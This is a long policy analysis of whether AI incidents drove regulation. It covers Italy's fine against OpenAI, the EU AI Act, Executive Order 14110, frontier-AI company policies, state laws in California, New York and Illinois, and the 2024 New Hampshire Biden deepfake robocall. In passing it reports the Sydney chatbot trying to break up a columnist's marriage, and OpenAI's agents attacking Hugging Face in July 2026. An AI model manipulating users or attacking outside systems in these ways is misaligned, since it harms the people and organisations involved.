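The Garante's investigation continued after ChatGPT came back. Its *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month information campaign. The charges now included OpenAI's failure to report the leak to the Garante. The others were the lack of a proven legal basis for training, an inadequate privacy notice, missing age verification, and the failure to run the 2023 campaign as ordered.

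OpenAI appealed, and the court suspended the fine in March 2025 on condition that the company provide a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the court of first instance, annulled the decision because the Garante no longer had the authority to make it. Under the GDPR, a company whose service crosses EU borders normally answers to one lead authority, in the country of its main EU office. If a company has no EU office, each national authority can act against it. OpenAI had no EU office when the Garante blocked ChatGPT, but the Irish authority formally recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its EU establishment on 15 February 2024, nine months before the fine.

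The Garante argued that it could still punish violations completed before that date, and it had sent Ireland only the parts of the case that concerned continuing ones. The judge rejected this distinction, relying on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, under which a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless there is already a final decision. She added that under the Garante's approach, a court would have to examine the violations before deciding which authority was competent.

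The court decided the case on competence, so it did not consider the other arguments or rule on whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR. The legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga stressed that the GDPR question remained undecided, in an analysis that PPC Land (2026) reported. The court also did not annul the 2023 restriction, which OpenAI had not challenged in this case. The Garante lost its only fine against OpenAI, but it had obtained the April 2023 changes through the threat of keeping ChatGPT out of Italy, well before it issued the fine.

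### Why the leak led to a state order and Sydney did not

Sydney's behavior was far stranger than a leak of chat titles and card details, but only the leak was followed by government action. The most likely reason is that the Garante already had a law it could apply to ChatGPT and a procedure for using it within days. Il Foglio (2023), an Italian newspaper, wrote at the time that the order had reminded the public that European data protection law already regulated AI. South Korea's fine over Lee Luda was also based on an existing privacy law.

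The existence of a law does not fully explain why the Garante acted against ChatGPT but not Bing's chatbot. Bing's chatbot also ran on an OpenAI model, so the Garante's complaints about training data and false information would have applied to it in much the same way. But Microsoft had long had its main EU establishment in Ireland, so the Garante would normally have had to leave the matter to the Irish authority. Bing's chatbot was also still in limited preview, while ChatGPT was open to the public. Jurisdiction and the number of users may have mattered as much as the legal grounds.

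A regulator could sometimes use a privacy law to act on what a chatbot said, as the Garante did with Replika. It objected to the app's replies to children and could frame that objection as a matter of age checks and lawful processing. It would have been much harder to do the same for a newspaper columnist in his thirties who had deliberately provoked a chatbot into declaring its love.

Italy's orders applied an existing law to particular companies, so the ratings for those orders concern the decision to use the law, not the law itself.

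| Event | What followed | Rating | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney's conversations | Microsoft's limits on chat length | Triggered | High |
| Sydney's conversations | Rules outside Microsoft | Independent | Moderate; "cited" is possible |
| Press reports on Replika | Italy's order against Luka | Triggered | Low; no single event stands out |
| ChatGPT data leak | Italy's order against OpenAI | Accelerated | Moderate |
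| ChatGPT data leak | The nine measures of April 2023 | Independent | Moderate; the measures address older problems |
| ChatGPT data leak | The charge of failing to report it, in the annulled fine | Triggered | High |

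## Rules for advanced AI written before any disaster, 2021 to mid-2026

Most of the major rules for advanced AI were not responses to a disaster. Between April 2021 and July 2026, the European Union, the White House, three American states and the leading AI companies all wrote safety rules for powerful models, although no such model had yet caused a catastrophe. Lawmakers therefore do not always wait for an accident before they act.

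Someone who thinks incidents drive regulation could still explain these rules. Expert warnings or a capability shock may have had the same effect as an incident. A capability shock is a public surprise at what an AI system can do, as distinct from a failure that does harm. Another possible explanation is that the rules are weaker than they would have been after a disaster.

### The EU AI Act before and after ChatGPT

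The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. Its *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)206* (2021) traces the proposal to a pledge by the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, in her programme for 2019 to 2024, to legislate on the human and ethical implications of AI. The Commission published a White Paper with policy options in February 2020 and then consulted the public. It also said it was responding to requests from the EU's heads of government, who had called in 2017 for a "sense of urgency to address emerging trends" such as AI, and from the European Parliament, which had sent the Commission its own draft regulation in October 2020.

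None of these reasons was an AI accident. *The politics of Artificial Intelligence regulation and governance reform* (2022) also dates the EU's work on an AI policy to 2017. The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal probably gave the Commission a good example of something it already meant to regulate. The scandal was in the news while the Commission was finishing its draft, and the proposal treated AI systems that help authorities decide who gets public benefits as high-risk. But the Commission had published its White Paper almost a year before the Dutch cabinet resigned over the scandal, and the list of high-risk uses also covered hiring, credit scoring and policing.

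The Commission had designed the Act around uses of AI, planning to ban a few, regulate the high-risk ones and leave most others alone. A model that people can use for almost anything fits badly into this scheme. Linklaters' *European Parliament reaches deal on AI Act* notes that the proposal had no specific provisions for such models. The word "chatbot" appeared once in the proposal's 108 pages, according to *Behind EU lawmakers' challenge to rein in ChatGPT and generative AI*, a spring 2023 Reuters report by Coulter and Mukherjee.

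OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and it became the clearest example of a capability shock, but the EU had started drafting rules for general-purpose AI before the release. The member states' governments adopted their common position on the AI Act on 6 December, and six days was too short a time to negotiate its provisions on general-purpose AI. According to the press release *Council of EU: General Approach on AI Act* (2022), some of the high-risk requirements would apply to such systems, but a later legal act would settle how. The Parliament had been debating the subject since the summer of 2022, according to *Byte by byte* (2023), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying.

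ChatGPT had a much clearer effect on the Parliament's text. In February 2023, Dragoș Tudorache, one of the two members leading the Parliament's work on the Act, told Reuters that generative AI was "not going to be covered" in depth. He said he was more afraid of Big Brother than of the Terminator. By March, he and his colleague Brando Benifei wanted to classify systems like ChatGPT as high-risk. In April, a small group of members wrote new rules for these models in 11 days.

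Coulter and Mukherjee give two main reasons for the change. ChatGPT had become the fastest-growing app in history, and the Future of Life Institute, an organisation backed by Elon Musk, had published an open letter warning of existential risk. On 17 April the dozen members drafting the Act signed their own letter, in which they agreed with parts of the first and asked world leaders to hold a summit on advanced AI. The same day, Tudorache and Benifei proposed that companies disclose the copyrighted material in their training data.

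That copyright clause might have been partly a response to an incident in the broad sense, because Getty Images was suing the maker of the image generator Stable Diffusion for using its photographs. Italy had also stopped OpenAI from processing Italians' data two weeks earlier, but Reuters does not give this as a reason. Tudorache himself explained, in an interview for *EU AI Act trilogue to wrangle foundation models, governance issues* (Fleming-Jones, 2023), that such models had become a significant factor only after the Commission published its proposal.

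Two European Parliament committees agreed on a text of the AI Act on 11 May 2023. It included duties for providers of foundation models, a new category for models that developers can adapt to many tasks. Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act proposals introduce new obligations for foundation models* (2023) describes these duties as perhaps the most significant change from the earlier drafts. Providers would have to show the authorities what risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy they could reasonably foresee.

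The Parliament had by then dropped a proposal to classify all such systems as high-risk. Corporate Europe Observatory attributes this to lobbying. It counted 277 meetings on AI that members of the Parliament had registered in 2023 by mid-October. Two-thirds were with companies and trade associations, and the busiest month was March, when the high-risk proposal appeared. The group is an advocacy organization, and meetings do not prove influence, but the order of events fits its account. France, which hoped that its start-up Mistral would produce a European rival to ChatGPT, then joined Germany and Italy in resisting strict duties. Agence Europe reported that the negotiators nevertheless settled the issue within the first 22 hours of their final talks in December 2023.

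The final Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document them and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties took effect in August 2025.

### The White House and Bletchley Park in 2023

The US government had no comparable bill waiting when ChatGPT came out. In the federal AI documents from 2016 to 2020 that Schiff read, officials justified action with events and statistics that were overwhelmingly about economic benefits and competition with other countries. Yet on 21 July 2023 seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, made voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing models for security risks before release. On 30 October President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to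 make developers of the most powerful models share their safety test results with the government.

According to *Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023), an Associated Press report, Biden thought the government had responded too late to the dangers of social media and did not want to repeat the mistake with AI. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, said Biden was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone". Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had heard how software could clone a voice from three seconds of speech.

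Biden had also watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David, in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine and kills its crew. Reed, who watched it with him, said that if Biden hadn't already been worried about AI, he "saw plenty more to worry about". This fictional disaster is the best-documented AI disaster behind the order, but it can't have started the work, because the film only reached American cinemas in July 2023, after months of White House meetings on AI.

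ChatGPT more plausibly prompted the order. According to *Arati Prabhakar*, a press profile of Biden's science adviser, she showed him the chatbot about six months before he signed the order. They had it explain an obscure legal case to a six-year-old, then turn the case into a legal brief and a song, and Biden immediately asked how people would use it. The profile suggests that the order might not have happened without her. Profiles often credit their subjects in this way, but the demonstration fits Reed's account of how the president learned about AI.

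Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, may also have played a small part. *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, a profile of Reed, says he invited three outside experts to the White House in spring 2023, when Americans were starting to worry about AI. It cites Sydney's attempt to break up a columnist's marriage as an example of what worried them. This is the closest link between Sydney and a government rule, but the journalist makes it, not Reed.

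Some parts of the order responded to harm that had already happened. Biden wanted to protect older people from scammers who clone a relative's voice, and Boak and O'Brien say the possibility of false images and sounds led him to prioritize labelling AI-generated content. Civil rights groups pressed for limits on algorithmic tools, and facial recognition had already contributed to mistaken arrests. These harms had built up case by case, like an indicator in Kingdon's scheme. The duty to report safety tests did not respond to past harm, because no frontier model was known to have done the kind of damage the tests were meant to detect.

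Two days after Biden signed the order, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak opened an international summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. Sunak had announced the summit in June, about a week after hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Expert warnings probably mattered more to the summit than to any other measure that year.

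### Companies' safety frameworks

Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. Under the policy, the company would test its models for dangerous capabilities, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon, and each AI Safety Level required certain safeguards. If the models improved faster than the safeguards, the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. A policy like this is meant to make a worrying test result lead to the precautions that would otherwise follow an accident.

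OpenAI published a similar framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger TheZvi reviews Anthropic's assessment of its own policy and accepts that the policy led both companies to write theirs, and that SB 53 and the RAISE Act later turned the idea into law. The dates are consistent with this, but governments were also asking for such documents, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish them. Anthropic's example and the governments' requests both seem more likely causes than any AI failure.

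Anthropic (2026) announced a third version of its policy on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call it the most significant update so far. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) drops the pledge to pause and relies instead on a published roadmap of safety goals and on risk reports, some of which outside experts review. It also has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Firstpost reports that Anthropic dropped the pledge because of "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

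*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic insider, points out that the company had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if its rivals did not make similar ones, though it concedes that readers could easily have got a different impression. TheZvi reports that Anthropic was also disappointed that the policy had not produced agreement on how dangerous particular models were, especially in biology, and that governments had acted very slowly. An inconclusive test gives a company much less reason to stop than an accident would. By 8 July 2026 Anthropic had revised the new policy four more times.

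### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in the California legislature in February 2024 to act before an accident happened. "Let's not wait for something bad to happen," he told TechCrunch, as quoted in Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most respected AI researchers, supported the bill. Supporters argued from what such experts expected, not from anything that had happened. According to Fortune (2024), they talked about bioweapons and nuclear escalation, while opponents talked about companies leaving the state.

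California's SB 1047 would have required anyone spending $100 million on a model to write, publish and follow a safety plan, according to TheZvi's *Newsom vetoes SB 1047*. It would also have required safety testing and a way to shut the model down. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not "wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action". But he also wrote that a state law "must be based on empirical evidence and science", a condition that is hard to meet without a catastrophe or at least some smaller failure. He contrasted SB 1047 with more than a dozen bills he had just signed on "specific, known risks". He also objected that the bill covered only the largest models, regardless of how they were used, when smaller ones might prove as dangerous.

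The bills Newsom signed in the same few weeks make a fairly good comparison. Fortune counted 17, on subjects from election deepfakes to watermarks. They dealt with harms that voters could already see, while SB 1047, which he vetoed, dealt with one that nobody had seen. The comparison is imperfect because SB 1047 would also have cost powerful companies more. Newsom opened his veto message by noting that California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

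In a statement on the California State Senate website, Wiener called the veto a missed opportunity but said the debate had forced the major AI companies to be specific about their safety measures. He tried again with SB 53, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto, with no AI catastrophe in between. Newsom had received a report from a group of experts that included the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, and Anthropic supported the bill. His office cited the federal government's failure to act as a reason for signing.

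SB 53 also requires much less than SB 1047. According to ITPro's *California has finally adopted its AI safety law*, it requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, and it protects employees who disclose serious dangers. It drops SB 1047's required safety testing and shutdown switch, and lowers the fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. But it still applies only to the largest models, which suggests that Newsom had objected more to the burden on companies than to singling those models out.

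New York weakened its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in a similar way, but after the governor had signed it. The legislature passed the bill in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

According to an early Mondaq summary, the Act's December 2025 version required developers to test whether a frontier model created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm before releasing it. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amended Act, as Mondaq (2026) describes it, borrows much of California's wording. It requires developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, and it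 lowers the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

Although the amendment weakened parts of the law, it lowered the threshold for a catastrophe to more than 50 casualties and gave a new state office the power to write further rules. New York also kept a much shorter deadline than California for reporting incidents. Still, California's law explains most of the changes better than any AI incident does.

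Illinois enacted its own frontier AI law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, five days before OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. If the governor had signed the bill two weeks later, almost everyone would have called it a response to the attack.

### How much expert warnings and ChatGPT explain

| Rule | Dependence on an AI incident | More likely causes | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, as proposed in 2021 | Independent | Political commitments from 2017 to 2020 | High |
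| AI Act's duties for general-purpose models | Independent | ChatGPT, on top of existing drafts | Moderate; lawsuits may have shaped the copyright clause |
| White House commitments of July 2023 | Independent | ChatGPT | Moderate |
| Executive Order 14110, safety test reports | Independent | ChatGPT; regret over social media | Moderate |
| Executive Order 14110, labelling of AI content | Shaped | Fake images and voice-cloning scams | Low; no single event stands out |
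| Bletchley summit | Independent | Expert warnings; ChatGPT | Moderate |
| Anthropic's policy of 2023 | Independent | Fear of future capabilities | Moderate |
| Anthropic's rewrite of 2026 | Independent | Competition and weak regulation | Moderate |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) and SB 53 | Independent | Expert warnings; inaction in Washington | Fairly high |
| RAISE Act | Independent | California's example | Moderate |
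| Illinois SB 315 | Independent | Probably the other states' laws | Low; timing only excludes the Hugging Face attack |

ChatGPT's release would score high on the dependence scale if the scale covered capability shocks. The executive order would probably count as "triggered", because the White House was not moving toward anything like it before 2023. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models would count as "accelerated", because the member states had already agreed to regulate these models but had put off deciding how.

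The release also met most of Birkland's conditions for a focusing event. It was sudden and rare, officials learned of it when everyone else did, and it revealed possible future harm. But it had no definable group of victims, which may be why politicians saw such different dangers in it. Members of the European Parliament wrote about copyright, Biden worried about fake voices, and the Bletchley declaration addressed catastrophic harm.

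The effect of ChatGPT's release is hard to separate from that of expert warnings. Researchers had warned about advanced AI for years without getting a law, and politicians started to listen in the months after ChatGPT came out. But neither the release nor the warnings explain the original AI Act, which the European Commission proposed 19 months before ChatGPT was released. The EU regulates products routinely, so it seems to need less prompting than Congress does.

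### Whether the rules came out weaker

In the United States, most of the duties that were dropped could have stopped or delayed a model. California dropped required safety testing and the shutdown switch, New York dropped its test for unreasonable risk, and Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause. Most of the remaining duties were to publish plans and report problems. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, ending its requirement that developers report their safety tests. The White House had counted that requirement among the order's main achievements.

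The Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths led Congress to require safety review of new drugs, which reformers had thought out of reach, and they suggest that an AI disaster might have led to a similar requirement. New York's original test for unreasonable risk was a milder version of such a review, because developers would have judged their own models. The state dropped the test before it took effect.

But bills are weakened for many reasons, and a disaster doesn't protect every clause, as the same reformers found with advertising. Industry opposition alone could explain Newsom's veto and New York's amendments. Trump had promised during his campaign to revoke Biden's order, and he could do so with a signature because Congress had never passed its contents into law. Industry opposition and the lack of a disaster are probably compatible explanations, since a disaster with identifiable victims is one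 of the few things that make it politically risky to side with an industry.

The AI Act is the best evidence that strong rules can come without a disaster. Its duties for the most powerful models are binding, and a provider that breaks them can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. For a large company, that is far more than New York's $3 million. It is less certain that the EU will keep its rules that strong. Csernatoni (2025), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, warned that the EU's recent turn towards deregulation could erode democratic oversight of AI and the EU's credibility as a rule-maker.

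## The New Hampshire robocall of January 2024

On the evening of 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of Democrats in the state got an automated phone call in what sounded like President Biden's voice. The voice complained of "a bunch of malarkey", one of Biden's favourite expressions, and told them to save their votes for the general election in November, although people who vote in a primary can still vote in the general election. The message was a deepfake, a synthetic recording that passes for a real person, and Biden had nothing to do with it.

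Eighteen days after the calls, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone calls in the United States, announced that it had made AI-generated voices in robocalls illegal. The FCC had written down the substance of the rule two months before the calls, although the timing of the announcement alone makes this look like one of the clearest cases of an AI incident leading to a rule.

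### How Steve Kramer made the calls

The FCC's *In the Matter of Steve Kramer* (2024) reconstructs the scheme from emails, text messages and an interview with Kramer. He was a political consultant who had done some work for Dean Phillips, a congressman running against Biden for the Democratic nomination. He said the Phillips campaign knew nothing about the calls. On Saturday 20 January he emailed a script to an acquaintance, a street magician in New Orleans, who ran it through ElevenLabs voice-cloning software and sent back a recording a little over an hour later. Kramer's father paid the magician $150.

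Kramer hired Voice Broadcasting to place the calls and gave it a list of likely Democratic voters. He chose to have the calls display the phone number of Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party, as Fortune (2024) reported. Biden had not put his name on the New Hampshire ballot, and Sullivan was helping to run a write-in campaign for him. Kramer found her number in a campaign finance filing. He later told investigators that people are more likely to answer a local number.

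With his permission, Voice Broadcasting added a sentence telling people to call Sullivan's number if they wanted to stop getting calls. She got the first response at about 6:17 that evening and ten more by about eight, while she was out at dinner. The next morning she reported the calls to the state attorney general's office.

Early estimates of how many people the calls reached were mostly too high. Nomorobo, a call-monitoring service, estimated between 5,000 and 25,000 calls, according to the New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Voter Suppression AI Robocall Investigation Update* (2024). NHPR's *NH attorney general, FCC trace AI robocalls impersonating Biden back to Texas* (2024) gave a figure of roughly 20,000 people. The companies' records showed 9,581 calls. Biden won the primary on write-in votes, but nobody knows how many people listened to the message or stayed home because of it.

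Because the caller ID was false, investigators had to trace the calls back through the phone companies. The Industry Traceback Group, a telecom industry body, identified Lingo Telecom, a Texas company, as the first carrier to handle many of the calls. Lingo named Life Corporation as the customer that sent them, and Life named Voice Broadcasting, which had the same owners. The attorney general publicly identified Life and Lingo on 6 February, 16 days after the calls. The public learned of Kramer's part only on 23 February, when the magician told NBC News about it. Kramer admitted it three days later.

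Kramer has since presented the calls as a public service. He testified that he was worried about the lack of rules on AI in campaigns and had made it his New Year's resolution to do something about it, according to Ramer's *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*. If so, he staged the calls as a warning. His actions at the time fit this account badly. The morning after the calls, he sent the magician a link to a news report with the message "shhhhhhh", and later told him that nobody could trace the calls. The magician also said that Kramer had asked him to delete their emails. Kramer could have wanted to publicize the danger while staying anonymous, but he came forward only after someone else had named him.

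### What the FCC ruled

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 bans calls to homes and mobile phones that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice" unless the person called has agreed beforehand. It makes exceptions for emergencies and allows the FCC to exempt some other calls. Congress didn't define "artificial" or "prerecorded". The FCC decided in *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) that a cloned voice is artificial because no person is speaking the words.

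They had some precedent for this. In 2020 the FCC considered "soundboard" calls, in which a live agent plays recorded clips to carry one side of a conversation. The companies that made these calls argued that they amounted to a conversation between two people, but the FCC replied that the Act has no exception for technology that works like a live caller. In 2023 a federal appeals court described artificial voices as including those that AI produces. When Congress passed the Act, it also found that people consider automated calls a nuisance regardless of their content or who makes them.

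The headline of the FCC's press release said that AI voices in robocalls were now illegal. *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, pointed out that the headline was too broad. Companies may still use an AI voice to call people who have agreed to it, but the agreement must be in writing if the call contains advertising. The caller must say at the start who is responsible for the message, and a sales call must offer a way to opt out of further calls.

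The ruling is about consent rather than deception, so even an honest AI call can break the law if the person called never agreed to it. The ruling probably made little difference to the legal status of Kramer's calls, since his message was a recording and the Act had restricted "prerecorded" voices since 1991. It matters more for AI systems that generate their side of a conversation as they go, because a company using one might have argued that it was equivalent to a live agent and that nothing had been recorded in advance.

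### How the FCC acted in 18 days

The FCC had already started work on the question, publishing a draft of its inquiry in October 2023 and the final text, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2023), in November. Brownstein's *FCC Declares AI-Generated Calls Subject to TCPA*, a law firm's summary, gives the date on which the FCC's chair, Jessica Rosenworcel, proposed the ruling.

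| Date | Step | Days from the calls |
|---|---|---|
| 25 October 2023 | FCC publishes its draft inquiry | 88 before |
| 16 November 2023 | FCC opens the inquiry | 66 before |
| 16 January 2024 | Comment period ends | 5 before |
| 21 January 2024 | Kramer's calls go out | 0 |
| 31 January 2024 | Rosenworcel proposes the ruling | 10 after |
| 2 February 2024 | Commissioners adopt it | 12 after |
| 8 February 2024 | FCC publishes it, with immediate effect | 18 after |

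In its November 2023 inquiry, the FCC had already stated that the Act's ban on artificial voices "encompasses current AI technologies that generate human voices", and it repeated this almost word for word in the ruling. It had also asked whether callers might use AI to disrupt elections by mimicking public officials, which is roughly what Kramer did two months later.

Few agencies would have been as well prepared to act as the FCC. On the last day for comments, five days before the calls, 26 state attorneys general asked it to count any AI-generated human voice as artificial. No commenter disagreed. The FCC was interpreting an existing law, so it needed neither an act of Congress nor a new regulation, and its interpretation could take effect on the day of publication.

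The commissioners mostly treated the New Hampshire calls as one example among several when they explained the ruling. The ruling mentions the calls only in a footnote, which cites a news story about them with a 2023 story about scammers who clone the voices of people's relatives. Rosenworcel listed calls that confuse people about when to vote alongside other examples, such as a fake Tom Hanks selling dental plans. Commissioner Geoffrey Starks gave the New Hampshire calls more weight and described them before any other case.

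Still, the calls probably affected the date of the ruling. Agencies often leave an inquiry open for many months after comments close, but Rosenworcel proposed this ruling after 15 days, while the calls were national news. It is impossible to say how much time the calls saved, because an uncontested ruling might have come out that spring anyway. In a podcast interview at the end of February, Kramer said that without him "these regulations would have never changed". The November text shows that he was wrong about at least this ruling.

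### The fine, the settlement and the trial

In September 2024 the FCC fined Kramer $6 million under the Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009, not under its new ruling on AI. The act forbids callers to display a false number with intent to defraud or cause harm. FCC staff verified 3,000 of the calls, and the commission set the fine at $1,000 per call, then doubled the total because the conduct was so serious. Under the order, a violation doesn't depend on what the caller says, although a cloned voice can help prove bad intent. In 2023 the FCC had imposed a similar fine, $5.1 million, for a 2020 robocall campaign that also tried to discourage voting but didn't use a deepfake.

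Lingo Telecom's offence also concerned caller ID. American carriers have to vouch for the numbers on the calls they pass on, through a system meant to show whether a caller has the right to use a number. Lingo had carried nearly 4,000 of the calls, according to In Compliance Magazine's *FCC Reaches Settlement with Transmitter of Spoofed Election Calls*. The FCC proposed a fine of $2 million and settled for $1 million in August 2024. In the settlement, *In the Matter of Lingo Telecom, LLC* (2024), the company also agreed to a compliance plan that included stricter checks on its customers. Lingo had earlier said that it had no part in producing the calls and had followed all the rules.

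New Hampshire charged Kramer under its election laws with 11 felony counts of voter suppression, each with a maximum of seven years in prison, and 11 misdemeanour counts of impersonating a candidate. Kramer admitted to the calls, but his lawyers argued that the voter suppression law didn't apply because the primary was a meaningless straw poll, since the national party had not approved its date. They also argued that he had not impersonated a candidate, because the message never gave Biden's name and Biden was not a declared candidate in that primary. A jury acquitted him on all 22 counts in June 2025.

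These arguments had little to do with AI and would have worked as well if a human impressionist had voiced the call. A jury might have rejected them in a state with an ordinary primary. The verdict is therefore weak evidence about whether existing election laws can deal with deepfakes.

Three voters and the League of Women Voters, a civic group, had more success in a civil case. In May 2025 Voice Broadcasting and Life Corporation accepted a court judgment that resolved the claims against them, according to the League's *Federal Court Approves a Consent Agreement To Protect Citizens*. Kramer never responded to the lawsuit, and a magistrate judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire (2025) recommended judgment against him on all four counts, including violations of the Voting Rights Act and the 1991 telephone law. In November 2025 the court ordered him to pay each voter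 $7,500 and barred him from doing anything similar nationwide.

Kramer has said that he will pay neither the voters nor the FCC. CyberScoop's *FCC hits operative behind New Hampshire robocall with $6 million fine* reported that he had 30 days to pay before the FCC could refer the debt to the Justice Department. More than a year later, Insurance Journal (2025) reported that he was still refusing, and there is no public sign that the government has collected any of the fine. Lingo's $1 million penalty is the only large one known to have been enforced.

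### The technology companies' accord

Twenty technology companies signed an accord on election deepfakes at the Munich Security Conference on 16 February 2024, 26 days after the calls. They included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and X, as well as ElevenLabs, whose software had produced the fake Biden voice. The companies promised to work on ways to detect and label deceptive AI content, to respond to it on their platforms and to share what they learned. The accord was voluntary, covered only the 2024 elections and did not commit the companies to removing deepfakes.

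It defined deceptive content to include fake images and voices of candidates, as well as false information about when, where and how to vote. Kramer's calls fit that definition well, but the clause on voting information could have been included without them, since social media companies had banned false voting information for years.

The companies had also started to make similar promises before January. Google announced in September 2023 that political advertisers would have to disclose synthetic content, and Meta followed in November. OpenAI published its election policy, which banned impersonating candidates and misrepresenting how voting works, six days before Kramer's calls. More than 50 countries were due to hold national elections in 2024. In September 2023, two days before Slovakia's election, a fake recording had circulated there in which a party leader seemed to discuss buying votes.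 With an international conference scheduled and so many elections coming, the companies would very likely have signed something in Munich without the New Hampshire calls.

### State laws before and after the calls

Five states had laws on election deepfakes before the calls. Texas and California passed theirs in 2019, and Minnesota, Washington and Michigan in 2023. Fifteen more states passed one in 2024, bringing the total to 20, and about 28 had one by the end of 2025. The current total may be somewhat higher, since most legislatures met again in 2026. Most of these laws require a label on a deepfake of a candidate. A few, such as those in Texas and Minnesota, ban deceptive deepfakes for a set period before an election.

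The jump from five states to 20 in one year probably overstates the effect of the calls, because several of the bills were older. Wisconsin's dated from 2023, and legislators in Florida and Indiana had filed theirs by early January 2024. New Hampshire's own law on deepfakes in political advertising was also already a bill before the legislature at the beginning of that month. The fake Biden gave sponsors an excellent example, but the number of states had already more than doubled in 2023, as image and voice generators became cheap and easy to use. With a presidential election coming as well, 2024 would have been a busy year for these bills even without the calls.

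The texts of the laws also contain little that points to New Hampshire. They mostly deal with deepfakes of candidates in any medium and include nothing specific to telephone calls. Some might not have applied to Kramer, who could have repeated his argument that Biden was not a candidate. The calls may have won votes for some bills, particularly in states that had never considered such a bill, but showing this would require a state-by-state comparison of committee votes.

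California legislators introduced two of the main bills a few weeks after the calls, but the public argument for them came to center on a different deepfake. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos, posted a parody campaign ad that used a clone of Kamala Harris's voice, and Elon Musk shared it. Governor Newsom wrote that such ads should be illegal and that he would soon sign a bill to make them so. He signed the bills in September, the same month he vetoed SB 1047.

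### Court rulings on free speech

Kohls sued at once. In October 2024 a federal judge, John Mendez, blocked most of a California law that let candidates and others sue over deceptive election content. Because the law restricted political speech based on its content, California had to show that no less restrictive measure would work, and Mendez held that it had not. He reasoned that the law went well beyond fraud and defamation to cover content merely likely to harm a candidate's prospects, and that people could answer a fake with their own speech. The law exempted parody only if the maker added a label in large type, which Kohls said would have filled the screen. For the time being, Mendez left in force the requirement that audio recordings carry a spoken disclosure, which was the part of the law most relevant to fake phone calls.

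In August 2025 Mendez struck that law down under the First Amendment. He also struck down a second California law, which required large platforms to block or label election deepfakes, but on the narrower ground that federal law protects platforms from liability for what their users post. A court struck down Hawaii's law in early 2026 after a challenge by the Babylon Bee, a satirical website. In Minnesota, a federal judge refused in January 2025 to suspend the state's law. She found that Kohls had no standing because his videos were labelled as parodies, and that a legislator who had sued with him had waited too long. She did not decide whether the law was constitutional, and X challenged it separately that April.

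These rulings do more to threaten the laws that were supposed to prevent another fake Biden call than to protect people who make such calls. Judges objected to rules that could punish satire and commentary about politicians. But in a 2018 case about political clothing at polling stations, the Supreme Court noted that states may ban messages meant to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. A law limited to such messages would cover most of what was harmful in Kramer's script and would probably survive a court challenge, whether or not the caller used AI.

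### Federal proposals that stalled

Congress has not passed a law on election deepfakes. A bipartisan group of senators introduced a bill in September 2023 to ban deceptive AI content about federal candidates. A Senate committee approved it in May 2024, four months after the calls, but the full Senate never voted on it. The Federal Election Commission asked for comments on a similar rule in 2023, but in September 2024 it declined to write one and said that its existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation applied whether or not AI was used.

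The FCC itself tried to go further. In *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), it proposed that callers should tell people when they use AI. It also proposed requiring disclosure of AI content in political advertisements, which the law firm Perkins Coie was tracking. The agency had completed neither proposal when Donald Trump won the presidency that November, and it has since moved towards looser regulation.

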